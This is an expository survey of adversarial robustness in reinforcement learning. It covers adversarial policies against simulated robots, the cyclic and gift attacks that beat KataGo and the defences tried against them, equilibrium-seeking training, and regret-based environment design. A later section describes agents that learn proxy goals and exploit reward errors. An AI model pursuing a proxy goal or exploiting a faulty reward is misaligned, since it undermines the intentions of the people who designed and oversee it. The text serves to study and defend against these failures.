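A failure that almost never happens in ordinary play can happen in nearly every game against an opponent that tries to cause it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, searched for such opponents in contests between simulated robots. Their victims had learned through self-play, competing against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained a new opponent, known as an adversarial policy, against it for 20 million steps. This opponent could influence the victim only by moving its own body, which the victim observed, and could not alter the victim's sensor readings or network.

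In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted pose throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the sight of the blocker must have caused the falls. In sumo wrestling, a wrestler who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

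The adversaries pushed the activity inside the victims' networks far outside its usual range. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses, because opponents that moved at random produced almost equally unusual activity but won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner. In a penalty shoot-out, though, random or motionless opponents won up to half the time. Training led the adversaries to the minority of unusual situations that made these victims lose.

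Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, then won at least as often as the old one had. It had to win differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, which gave Gleave and colleagues some hope that repeated rounds of training would remove weaknesses one by one. Later experiments tested this approach on Go programs far stronger than any human player.

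### How KataGo plays and how it loses

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations by adding positions to a tree one at a time and evaluating each with the network. Each addition is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. With its December 2023 network, it needs about 64 visits per move to play better than any human. KataGo learns through self-play. It plays millions of games against itself, and the network learns to predict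 the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.

An idealised form of self-play provably reaches an equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit the program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested how close KataGo had come to this. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing and trained the adversary again.

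The new adversary discovered what is now called the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as even an amateur would, but its network keeps evaluating the ring as safe. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

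The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

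### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

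In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks. They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker could not beat with little compute. They first attacked the December 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions more than three times as much as the one from May.

To encourage a different kind of attack, they trained one adversary starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It learned what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, a move that works only if KataGo can capture one back. Go's superko rule, which bans recreating an earlier board position, forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. This adversary won 91% of games against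 KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo. Its win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits because the trap is only two or three moves deep and a longer search finds it. Another adversary, trained further from the cyclic one, won 65% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. Training it from an earlier adversary took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one graphics processor of a standard type), or 0.7% of the computing used to train the network it beat.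 The share rises to 9% if all the earlier training it built on is included. Pelrine reproduced this attack by hand on his third attempt, against the December network with 4,096 visits.

The small share of hand-made positions explains part of the failure. If 0.08% of training games start from cyclic positions, losing all of them would raise a network's average failure rate by only 0.08 percentage points. An opponent who reaches such positions in every game makes them 1,250 times as common as in training. The change-of-distribution bound multiplies the training loss by this ratio, $W$, so even a low training loss leaves hardly any guarantee. The calculation assumes that the opponent's positions resemble the hand-made ones. Rings of a new shape fall under the bound's other term, which covers conditions absent from training.

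### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran the full adversarial training loop, with a much larger share of adversarial games. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the network trained on 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off. The adversary then trained against the improved network.

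The defence worked against adversaries used in training. With 16 or more visits, each network usually beat the adversary from its own training and all the earlier ones, and with 256 visits it won more than 95% of games against the latest. Few of the networks reached 100%, even though every adversary was a weak player. The final network was modestly weaker in ordinary play, winning only 34% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

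The ninth adversary, which trained against this final network, beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary that had never played the networks from the intermediate rounds. Its training took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It also used a cyclic strategy. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture while KataGo builds a long ring, then threatens to cut the ring at a weak joint. KataGo repairs the joint when it should be capturing stones, and loses the whole ring on the next move. The fresh adversary used 600 visits to its victim's 512, but it still won more than half its games with only 64, so the extra search does not explain its wins.

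The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight rarely beat the networks they had trained against once those networks used 16 visits or more. Someone who stopped after the eighth round could have wrongly concluded that the defence had succeeded. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier networks, including those three. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker adversaries had got stuck in training.

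Training the adversaries to find attacks also took about 18 times as much compute as training the networks. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the networks used 282.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Each layer of a transformer can relate any part of the board to any other, so it is not restricted to neighbouring points.

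Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. With 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. A cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at that setting. Training the adversary, including the earlier adversary it started from, took 4.7 times as much computing as training the transformer. But the transformer had received less than 2% of the computing used to train KataGo's May 2024 network, so the ratio is weak evidence of how hard transformers are to attack.

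Other tests are more informative. The original adversary had never played a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also built a cyclic position on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly dropped to 1.7%. Distance is unlikely to be the main difficulty on such a small board.

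A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has produced better results, but on a weaker test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this design on 24 games from the original cyclic attack. Their measure of how likely the attack was to succeed was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The test was weaker because they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's defended networks had also resisted old attacks before losing to new ones.

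### What the defences gained

The table gives the new adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the victim. The computing column shows the total compute used to train each adversary as a share of that used to train its victim. Dashes mark unreported figures.

| Victim | Adversary | Computing | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | — | 97% | — |
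| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 6% | 91% | — | — |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 13% | — | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, more such positions | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | — | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 26% | — | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from an early version | 5% | 81% | 4% | — |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from the original | 9% | 91% | 5% | — |
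| Transformer | Cyclic | 467% | — | — | 78% |

No adversary did as well at 4,096 visits against a defended network as the original did against the undefended one. The nine rounds helped most against fresh adversaries, both of which stopped improving while they were still winning only about one game in 20 at 4,096 visits. The original adversary, by contrast, soon beat deep search once it had learned to beat shallow search. There may also be fewer attacks that work. The cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that other shapes had stopped working.

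The compute needed to train a new attack did not rise steadily, though. Retraining a cyclic adversary took about 1,150 GPU-days for the May 2023 network, 1,100 for December 2023 and 293 for May 2024. After 500 GPU-days, one of the fresh adversaries was winning more than 60% of its games against the nine-round network at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended network. The fresh adversaries' failure at 4,096 visits does not show that the network is safe at that setting, since the ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games there. Progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

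### Why new cyclic attacks keep working

David Wu, KataGo's developer, now attributes the weakness mainly to the program's training data. Rings rarely form in self-play. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may or may not enclose safe space of its own. The group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. Each group has its own number of adjacent empty points, and one ring can contain another. These features combine into an enormous number of situations that call for different play. KataGo has learned to handle similar complexity in ordinary fights because self-play contains so many of them, but little of that skill carries over to rings. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws, and its training then doesn't reward it for finding others.

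This account fits the transformer result. Tseng's transformer learned only from its own games, where rings would also have been rare, so it should have developed similar flaws despite its different design. The account also fits the results of the nine rounds of training. The share of adversarial games in those rounds was more than 200 times the 0.08% that KataGo started with, but each round added games against only one adversary, which mostly used its own kind of ring. The network learned to beat that adversary but stayed vulnerable to other rings, even though the differences between them are minor to a human player and the same defence works against them all.

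Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that only meets opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a faulty way of judging groups that neither side ever exposes. The results of Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play cannot be the only cause. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the measured risk from the cyclic attack was still 70%. Human players also seldom build such rings, so a lack of examples would explain both cases.

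The gift attack seems to have a related cause. According to Wu, the shape it uses appears fairly often in normal games, but it is harmless there because the moves are played in a different order. The superko rule changes which move is best in only a tiny fraction of positions. When Wu varied that rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions did not change, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule even where the rule decides the game.

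If missing variety is the main problem, training against enough different attacks might solve it. Tseng and colleagues consider this possible because defending against any one attack takes little compute. Given the 18-to-1 compute ratio, the priority is to find attacks faster. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a program handles badly, without training an adversary.

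KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026. In late August its main training run began switching self-play to transformers, and by mid-September the developers described training as fast and healthy. No published work appears to have tested these networks against newly trained adversaries. Tseng's experiment gives reason to doubt that the new architecture is enough by itself to make KataGo robust, but it does not settle the question, because Tseng's transformer had far less training and never saw KataGo's hand-made positions. The new networks are stronger than their predecessors, but that may not make them more robust. Tseng's transformer and a comparable convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger during training.

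### Defences that aim for an equilibrium

Both Go teams recommend looking beyond self-play to methods that search for a Nash equilibrium. Let $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's expected return in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of policies $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\ \le\ V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\ \le\ V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2).$$

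The right-hand inequality is the worst-case bound. No opponent can push the first player's return below the equilibrium value while that player follows $\pi_1^*$. In Go, a program with an equilibrium policy for each colour would win at least half its games against any opponent if it played both colours equally often. This guarantee would be unusually complete because the adversary's set would contain every legal way of playing, whereas a robot can meet a surface that its designers left out of the set.

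Retraining in turns may never reach an equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, where best replies cycle endlessly. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, in which two players each choose heads or tails and the first player wins if the choices match. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, but best replies to the latest opponent keep switching between heads and tails.

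Their method, PATROL, keeps a small pool of policies for each side, two in most of the experiments. Each policy trains against whichever member of the opposing pool currently does best against it. If $u$ and $v$ are the strongest opponents of $\pi_2$ and $\pi_1$, training tries to shrink the gap

$$V(u,\pi_2)-V(\pi_1,v).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the strongest opponents possible, a gap of zero means that neither side can improve, so the pair is an equilibrium. If they are only the strongest in the pool, the gap can reach zero even when a stronger opponent exists outside the pool.

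In seven simple games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while ordinary self-play often did not. Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against PATROL's policies in five robot games and in the strategy game StarCraft II. These adversaries generally won less often than adversaries trained against self-play policies, although the difference was negligible for wrestling four-legged robots. On average, they also did no better than the opponent from PATROL's own training. Guo and colleagues used two established attack methods, each with the same settings for every kind of victim. The choice of settings can matter a lot, as Andam and colleagues showed by training thousands of attackers against walking robots, so stronger adversaries may well exist.

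The accompanying theorem states that training converges to an approximate equilibrium. It assumes a zero-sum game, a smooth value function, a small enough learning rate, a value network large enough to be accurate, and enough practice episodes to estimate the returns. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many episodes. Guo and colleagues say the result holds even for the irregular value functions of complex games. But one step of the proof uses an inequality that holds when the value function is concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's. They derive this inequality only for pairs of successive policies in training, but apply it to the distance from the equilibrium. For irregular value functions, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

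Guo and colleagues also state that the guarantee covers games in which both players move at the same time and does not carry over to games with alternating turns, such as Go. Nor, they say, does it ensure any particular win rate. In the runner-and-blocker game, one of PATROL's two policies won only 24% of games against its own training partner, so its guaranteed win rate cannot exceed 24%.

The zero-sum assumption also matters. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a game in which both players can gain by collecting coins. An adversary rewarded only for hurting its partner collected no coins, which left every partner with nothing. It made success impossible, as did the adversary that builds mazes with unreachable goals. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because one side's loss is always the other's win.

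Tseng and colleagues name two other candidates but did not test them. DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium directly, has worked in Stratego, a board game with a far larger tree of possible games than Go. Policy-space response oracles use many opponents, as the adversary populations in robot control do, but add new ones during training. The method calculates the best mixture of the policies found so far, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. At any stage, the mixture is safe only against opponents already in the collection. It becomes safe against everyone once no possible policy can beat it, and confirming that requires a search that would find a policy that beats it if one existed.

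## Maze agents trained on levels chosen to expose their mistakes

The Go adversaries could choose only their own moves, but in environment design the adversary chooses the environment, such as the walls of a maze that the agent has to find its way through. Mazes suit this research because a program can calculate the best possible return in a small maze exactly. Researchers can then measure the agent's true regret and check how close minimax-regret training comes to its guarantee.

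### Building levels by regret

Dennis and colleagues named their method PAIRED. Its adversary is a network that starts with an empty grid, places the agent and the goal, and then adds blocks one at a time. Two agents make several attempts at the finished maze. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist works with the adversary. The adversary and the antagonist both receive the estimated regret as their reward,

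$$\max_{\text{attempts}} V_{\text{antagonist}}\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{attempts}} V_{\text{protagonist}},$$

and the protagonist receives its negative. The antagonist's best attempt stands in for the best possible policy.

This adversary gains nothing by walling off the goal, because both agents then score zero. An adversary rewarded for low returns does favour unsolvable levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how strongly in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. They used programs to collect the levels on which the agent had the lowest return. With most training mixtures, about 80% of the collected levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ones. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

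Regret also keeps the difficulty close to what the protagonist can manage. Agents get more reward for solving a maze quickly, so the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes. The adversary therefore gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a policy with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds in every solvable level, provided that some single policy can do so and that the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose every success earns between 0.8 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2 in any level. A policy that fails in even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot have the lowest worst-case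 regret.

The first evidence of transfer came from human-designed mazes. Five agents trained with each method made ten attempts at each maze. PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained on levels chosen for low return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. Each agent saw only the squares near it, and Dennis and colleagues point out that PAIRED's corridors looked much like parts of a real maze from close up. The agents had probably seen many of the local views during training, even though the complete layouts were new to them.

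### Storing and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train, because it places dozens of blocks before it learns how good the maze was. Its regret estimate also depends on the antagonist. In a car-racing game, PAIRED often drew simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, observed. They replaced the level-building network with a search:

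1. Generate random levels, run the agent on them and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. Train the agent on levels drawn from the store, and update their estimates as it improves.

An earlier version of this method, called prioritised level replay, also trained the agent on the random levels from step 1. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. Let $p$ be the share of training that uses stored levels, and $B$ the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within

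$$2B(1-p)$$

of the smallest achievable. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the training uses random levels, this margin is 1, so the result guarantees nothing. Using the random levels only to find candidates for the store makes the margin zero. The agent then learns from fewer episodes, yet in the maze and car-racing tests it transferred better.

Random search rarely produces an intricate maze, however. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore introduced ACCEL, which makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the results with high estimated regret. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so that editing a level that exposes a mistake produces others that do. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built up mazes with more blocks and longer solutions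 than the other methods produced. On a set of mazes designed by people, its agents succeeded in nearly every attempt, while agents trained by replay without editing succeeded in fewer than 80%. ACCEL's guarantee, like PAIRED's, holds only if training reaches equilibrium.

In a two-player game, regret depends on both the opponent and the level. The opponent and the level that are each hardest on average may not be the hardest pair, so the MAESTRO method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent in a population.

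### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also navigate well to the wrong place. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and nearly every training maze has the cheese in the top-left corner. A mouse that always heads for the corner does as well in those mazes as one that heads for the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still goes efficiently to the corner, which is now empty.

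"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but very different behaviour in some others. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. This is potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a more capable agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

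Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse when training permits this. A level is revealing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Assume that in every other level, the best policies for the proxy goal are also best for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of revealing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment. $V(\pi,P)$ is the average true return of policy $\pi$ over the training distribution $P$, and $V(\pi,Q)$ is its average over the deployment distribution $Q$. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

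Training almost never finds the exact optimum, so let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall at which it may stop. The first theorem concerns ordinary training for the best average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$, optimal for the proxy goal, such that

$$V(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',P)-\varepsilon
\quad\text{and}\quad
V(\pi,Q)\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',Q)-\beta C.$$

For example, let 1% of training levels and all deployment levels be revealing, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $C=0.8$. The corner-seeking mouse loses nothing in 99% of training levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average shortfall is at most 0.01. Training may stop there. In deployment, the mouse can lose more than 0.8. The change-of-distribution bound also allows a loss this large, because revealing levels are 100 times as common in deployment and 100 times 0.01 is 1. The theorem shows only that training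 may accept such a policy, and a network may still learn the right goal.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If the worst-case regret of $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then for every distribution $Q$ over the adversary's set $\Theta$,

$$V(\pi,Q)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',Q)-\varepsilon.$$

The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then combine the best behaviour for each level and have zero regret everywhere, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the corner-seeking mouse doesn't qualify, because an adversary could choose a level where its regret exceeds 0.8. The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the result, and the designer doesn't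 need to know the proxy goal.

Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every distribution over $\Theta$ must have a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. If the adversary always finds a regret within $\eta$ of the true maximum, the policy's shortfall from optimal can reach $\varepsilon+\eta$. An adversary that cannot find or build a revealing level underestimates the corner-seeking mouse's regret by more than 0.8, which leaves almost no guarantee.

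### How rare the revealing levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions on three tasks, each in a 13-by-13 maze that the agent could see in full. In the third task, opening a chest uses up a key, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting spare ones. The last column gives the approximate share of revealing levels that domain randomisation needed to avoid the wrong goal.

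| Task | Reward for | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

They varied the share of revealing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents on no revealing levels and on only revealing levels. They tested each agent on 256 new revealing levels. When the share was lower than those in the table, randomised agents still did well in ordinary levels. In revealing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, so they had not simply forgotten how to navigate.

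Replay and ACCEL worked at lower shares of revealing levels. In the corner task, all the regret methods succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. With the exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one in 100,000. To calculate the exact regret, a program found the shortest path to the cheese or, in the third task, compared 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests. Replay with an estimated regret was the least robust of the regret methods.

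The regret methods took about twice as long to run because they use extra episodes to score levels, but the extra computing doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended randomised training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of one in 1,000, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, the agents with extended randomised training remained less robust than most regret-trained agents were after 200 million steps.

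The failures depended on how the mouse's input represented the dish, as well as on rarity. In the main dish experiment, the input marked the dish's position in six separate layers and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When each had one layer, even agents trained with domain randomisation were fairly robust at low shares. Adding layers for the dish made these agents much more vulnerable but hardly affected those trained with the regret methods.

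Agents could score well on average without reaching the theoretical guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze and tested a single agent from each training setting. Agents trained with stronger adversaries or more revealing levels handled more of the positions, but some still did badly at certain ones. Whenever training included some revealing levels, the cheese could have been at any of those positions, so a policy close to minimax regret would not have done badly at any of them.

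### Levels the adversary could not build

When none of the original levels are revealing, replay has no revealing levels to store. ACCEL also edits levels, but in the main experiments its edits moved walls, the mouse or other objects only in ways that kept ordinary levels ordinary, so agents trained with either method failed to learn the right goal. When the researchers let the edits move the cheese to a random square, or switch whether keys or chests were plentiful, ACCEL filled its store with revealing levels and could then prevent goal misgeneralisation, even though the original levels still included none. The new edits had added revealing levels to the set the adversary could choose from, so the agents were no longer generalising beyond that set.

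Another experiment did test agents outside that set, by training them with the cheese only within a square region around the corner and testing them with it anywhere. Agents trained by regret sometimes went to the cheese outside the region too, while agents trained by domain randomisation did badly whatever the region's size. The successful agents had learned a rule that happened to extend beyond the region, which the second theorem cannot explain because those cheese positions were outside $\Theta$.

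The guarantee therefore depends on the designer including the relevant variation in the simulator without knowing which variation will matter. If the designer never thinks of moving the cheese, the adversary can't choose levels where it has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect rich simulators and learned models of the world to make very broad level spaces practical. When only ordinary levels are available before deployment, they point to other approaches, such as agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

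They also assume that the reward is correct in revealing levels. This may be hard to ensure, since designers check rare cases least. A search for the agent's rare mistakes can also find rare errors in the reward. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in one maze out of 10,000. Ordinary training would hardly be affected. But a mouse heading for the cheese would have high regret in that maze, so a regret adversary would select the maze repeatedly, and training would teach the mouse to exploit the error.

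### Errors in estimating regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret without calculating the best possible return. They subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return that any attempt at the level had reached so far. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

The estimate fails because it relies on the highest return the mouse has already earned in a level, which may be lower than the highest return possible. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3, but the mouse has never earned more than 1 there and still earns 1. The true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0. Revealing levels have few chests, so a mouse seldom earns a high return in them by chance, and their estimated regret stays too low. The adversary did not choose these levels more often than random sampling would have, and ACCEL's edits seem to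 have made the problem worse by producing more of the levels that the adversary wrongly favoured.

Jiang and colleagues had described two estimates that later methods adopted. Positive value loss averages how far the agent's results exceed the predictions of its own value network, counting only the cases where they do. It is biased because it never looks beyond what the current policy can achieve. The other, MaxMC, compares those predictions with the best return so far:

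$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return yet achieved in the level, $\hat V(s_t)$ is the predicted return from the state at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both estimates on a simulated robot that uses laser readings to steer around obstacles. The test used 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall as the robot succeeds more often. Positive value loss was so noisy that it often gave high priority to levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the value network predicts poorly when the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings. With four robots in the same space, the regret methods did no better than domain randomisation.

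They propose a score that needs no estimate of the best return. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the score is

$$p\,(1-p),$$

which they call learnability. It is 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Their method runs the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores, and draws half its training levels from them.

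To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, because some of the low scores would have been due to chance. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but agents trained on learnable levels did much better on their own worst levels. In standard mazes, most methods likewise scored about the same on human-designed mazes and differed only on the worst levels. The early transfer results relied on human-designed mazes, so they are weak evidence about worst-case performance.

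An exact version of regret did as well as learnability in the single-robot tests. It scored each level by $1-p$ and used only levels known to be solvable. It performed poorly when the researchers removed that restriction, because an unsolvable level gets the highest possible score. The exact version's success on solvable levels is good evidence that the earlier methods did poorly because of their regret estimates, not the regret objective.

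Learnability may not be a safe replacement for regret when the danger is that the agent learns the wrong goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed far from its route. In such a level $p$ is 0, so learnability is also 0, while regret is close to its maximum. Learnability could still help early in training, when the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by wandering. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet studied learnability-based training as a way to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

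### Regret that no policy can remove

Even an exact regret adversary can leave an agent badly trained if the agent cannot see everything relevant. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal hidden at the left or right end. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for choosing the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while a policy that suited that particular maze would earn 1. The guessing agent's regret is therefore 1, and no policy can have regret below 1 in both versions of the maze.

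Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns 0.9 and failure 0. Regret in these is at most 0.9, so at equilibrium the adversary chooses only T-shaped mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes and fails every ordinary one still has the smallest achievable worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. In their experiments, agents trained using replay with exact regret trained almost entirely on T-shaped mazes and did poorly in ordinary ones.

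A game with 64 levers showed the problem even more clearly. Pulling the correct lever earned 1 and pulling any other lost 1. The agent could see which lever was correct in some levels but not in others, and the researchers multiplied rewards by ten in the levels where it could not. Random guessing in those levels has a regret of about 19.7, while regret in the other levels cannot exceed 2. Replay therefore trained its agents almost exclusively on levels that hid the answer, and they failed when the correct lever was visible.

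The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in rounds. After each round, it fixes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, then removes those levels. In the next round, the agent trains against an adversary that chooses from the remaining levels. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee and its worst regret on the remaining levels never rises. ReMiDi agents always pulled the correct lever when they could see it. However, the method requires knowing which observations each level can produce, which is seldom practical outside small simulations.

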